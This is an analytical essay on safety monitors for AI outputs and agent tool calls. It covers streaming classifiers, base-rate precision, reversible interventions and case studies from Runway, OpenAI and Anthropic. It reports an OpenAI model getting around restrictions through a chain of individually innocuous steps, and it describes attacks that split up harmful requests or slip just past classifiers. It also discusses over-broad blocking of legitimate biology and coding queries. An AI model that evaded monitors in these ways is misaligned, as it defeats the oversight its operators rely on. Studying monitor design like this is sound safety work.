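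The main argument for waiting is that harmless answers on sensitive topics can look harmful halfway through. Yu and colleagues used StreamSafe, whose outputs include the model's reasoning, to test the version of Qwen3Guard meant for complete responses. Its F1 on complete outputs was 95.3%, but when it classified the same outputs sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at some point. Most of those flags therefore probably came from the text being unfinished. SentGuard, which was trained on unfinished text, had an average false alarm rate of 7.4% over five test sets. Such training removes part of the reason to wait, though 7.4% is still far too high for stopping ordinary conversations.

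Reading further can also reveal harm. Some attackers scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking prompt and ask the model to put them together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the model starts to respond, because the response reassembles the pieces. A monitor that made its final decision from the prompt alone would miss them.

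But later text doesn't always make earlier text harmless. An attacker can ask for a scam email that ends with "This message is a fake" and then delete the last line. Waiting makes sense when context could show that a passage is harmless, as with a quotation or a scene in a novel. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent remain usable whatever follows them, so there is no reason to wait once the monitor has identified them as real with high confidence.

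### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, recall is 90% and the false alarm rate is 0.05%. Among a million outputs, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

90 / (90 + 500) ≈ 15%

The same monitor has very different precision in other traffic.

| Harmful outputs | Correct flags per million outputs | False alarms per million outputs | Precision |
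|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 495 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Precision would be above 99.9% on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, but that figure is almost no help in estimating precision in live use. A low refusal rate isn't enough to determine precision either. Anthropic's production-grade cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment, but that figure includes both correct flags and false alarms.

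Under the action rule, a 15% probability of harm justifies an intervention if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a wrong intervention (500 / 90). Most people would accept that ratio for an answer about nerve agents, but few would accept it for one that might contain a swear word.

The 15% is also an average over all flags. Suppose half of the false alarms, but only a tenth of the correct flags, have scores barely above the threshold. Then 9 of the 259 outputs with those scores are harmful, or 3.5%. An operator deciding where to set the threshold should look at this group, because a slightly higher threshold would release it.

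A second check can raise precision considerably. If it confirms 95% of the flagged outputs that are harmful and 5% of those that are harmless, about 86 correct flags and 25 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 77%, while recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

### How far the operator can undo a response

A wrong intervention does less damage if the operator or the user can reverse it, so C_false differs from one response to another.

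| Response | Effect on a harmless output | What the operator can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a chunk | The reader waits | Almost everything, by releasing the chunk |
| Escalate to another check | The check uses computation, and the reader may wait | Almost everything, if the text stays on hold |
| Switch to another model | The user may get a weaker answer | Most of it, if the user can switch back |
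| Stop generation | The user loses the rest of the answer | Part of it, by generating the answer again |
| Withdraw displayed text | The user loses text already in use | The removal, but not the interruption |
| Suspend an account | The user loses access to everything | The suspension, but not the lost time or missed deadlines |

Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, while wrongly switching models does 2, wrongly stopping the output does 10 and a wrong suspension does 1,000. If each response prevented all of the harm from a miss, the chance that a flag is correct would have to exceed about 2% to justify switching models, 9% to justify stopping the output and 91% to justify a suspension. A flag with a 15% chance of being correct would then justify either of the first two responses, but a suspension wouldn't be justified even after a second check raised that chance to 77%.

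Withdrawing text is less effective than it seems because the reader may already have read or copied it. If a wrong withdrawal does 5 units of harm and a correct one prevents only 20, a fifth of the total, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 20) = 20%, twice the threshold for stopping. Holding the text before showing it would have prevented all of the harm with little inconvenience to the reader.

Repeated flags can justify suspending an account, but someone should read the flagged outputs first because false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A toxicology teacher whose question triggers one false alarm will probably ask similar questions and trigger more. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.05% would give a user who receives 1,000 harmless answers a 1.4% chance of three or more false alarms, but the teacher's chance is probably higher.

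### Live video at Runway

*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a design that combines two of these responses, from Runway, a company that makes video-generating models. Runway first checks the user's input. While the video streams, its system sends frames to a classifier and halts the stream if the classifier finds prohibited content. The system then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be unacceptable in context.

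The final check can't affect what the user has already watched, but it can still prevent the video from spreading. Runway can therefore stop a live stream on a partial verdict, then decide whether to allow sharing using the full context.

Each live check takes less than 0.5 seconds on average. At 24 frames per second, half a second is 12 frames, and in tests some borderline inputs led to glimpses of nudity before the system stopped the stream. Exposure can last longer than the half second McDowell gives as the limit, because that figure is the average check time and leaves out the time between checked frames. The September 2026 post describes a system that Runway had tested before release, but it gives no recall, false alarm rate or latency percentile, so readers can't tell how often the system would halt a harmless video. The missing false alarm rate matters more because Runway also automatically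 suspends users who repeatedly violate its policies.

### Tool calls and long-running agents

Text on a screen usually does harm only after a person reads and acts on it. An AI agent's tool call may take effect immediately, and nobody can recall a sent email or reliably recover a deleted database. Once an irreversible call has run, r is zero and no intervention can prevent its direct effects, so the operator needs a verdict before the call runs.

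Holding an agent's tool call for a check is easier than holding streamed text. The call is complete before it runs, so the monitor can read all of it, and no reader is waiting for the next word. If an agent makes 200 calls in a session of several hours, holding each for half a second adds 100 seconds. The operator can reduce this delay by letting calls that only read public data run during the check.

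Even a complete call shows only part of what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model got around restrictions through series of steps that could individually look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. When the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

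A pause causes little delay if the user responds quickly, but it may set an overnight job back by hours. Leaving the decision to the user works well when the danger is that the agent exceeds the user's instructions. It does not protect against a user who wants the harmful result, and frequent false alarms may teach honest users to click "continue" without reading.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command that could have ended every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and did no damage. This case is a reason to judge severity by what an action could have done.

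OpenAI gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Replaying known failures can't show how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work. The company describes the first version as deliberately conservative and is still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access, but the record might look the same if the monitor had missed one.

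### Switching models at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of these classifiers flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic argued that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal.

Later benchmark results give a rough idea of what users lose when their tasks are diverted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The two groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

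At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms, and it isn't comparable with the cascade's 0.05%, which counts single exchanges. It still limits precision. If the rate were 5% and 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, at most 0.2% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. Switching models would then be justified only if a miss were at least about 500 times as bad as an unnecessarily weak answer. That ratio is easy to accept for biological weapons but harder to accept for routine programming.

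*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company chooses to block even though they are probably harmless. This amounts to setting the action threshold at a very low probability of harm. The margin also gives some protection against attacks, since a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. A new classifier blocked one reported attack technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

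A broad threshold can block many legitimate queries. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research but did not publish its recall, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

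Safeguards also vary with each model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists no biology switch for Opus 5, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has one. This follows from the action rule, since a miss is worse when the model can give more dangerous help. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because of the model's greater abilities. Its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The summary does not give the rates.

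Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. According to *Refusals and fallback*, these are biology, the development of competing models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity isn't on the list, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

A classifier can also intervene after the answer has begun. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the stream then ends with a refusal marker, and Anthropic asks developers to discard the partial text. If a developer has set up a fallback on Anthropic's servers, the second model instead keeps the text already sent and continues from it. On the next turn, the developer has to drop the first model's unfinished tool requests, but this doesn't undo any action the developer's program has already taken in response to them.

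A switch to a weaker model can last beyond the flagged answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again. On the developer platform, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A false alarm can therefore affect later answers too. App users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flag instead pauses the conversation and lets them edit the message.

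None of these remedies helps a user who doesn't know that a classifier intervened. Fable 5 originally applied a hidden safeguard to requests related to building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that after criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible and began giving developers a reason for each flag. Visible switches also help Anthropic, which asks users to report wrongly blocked requests, because users can only report blocks they notice.
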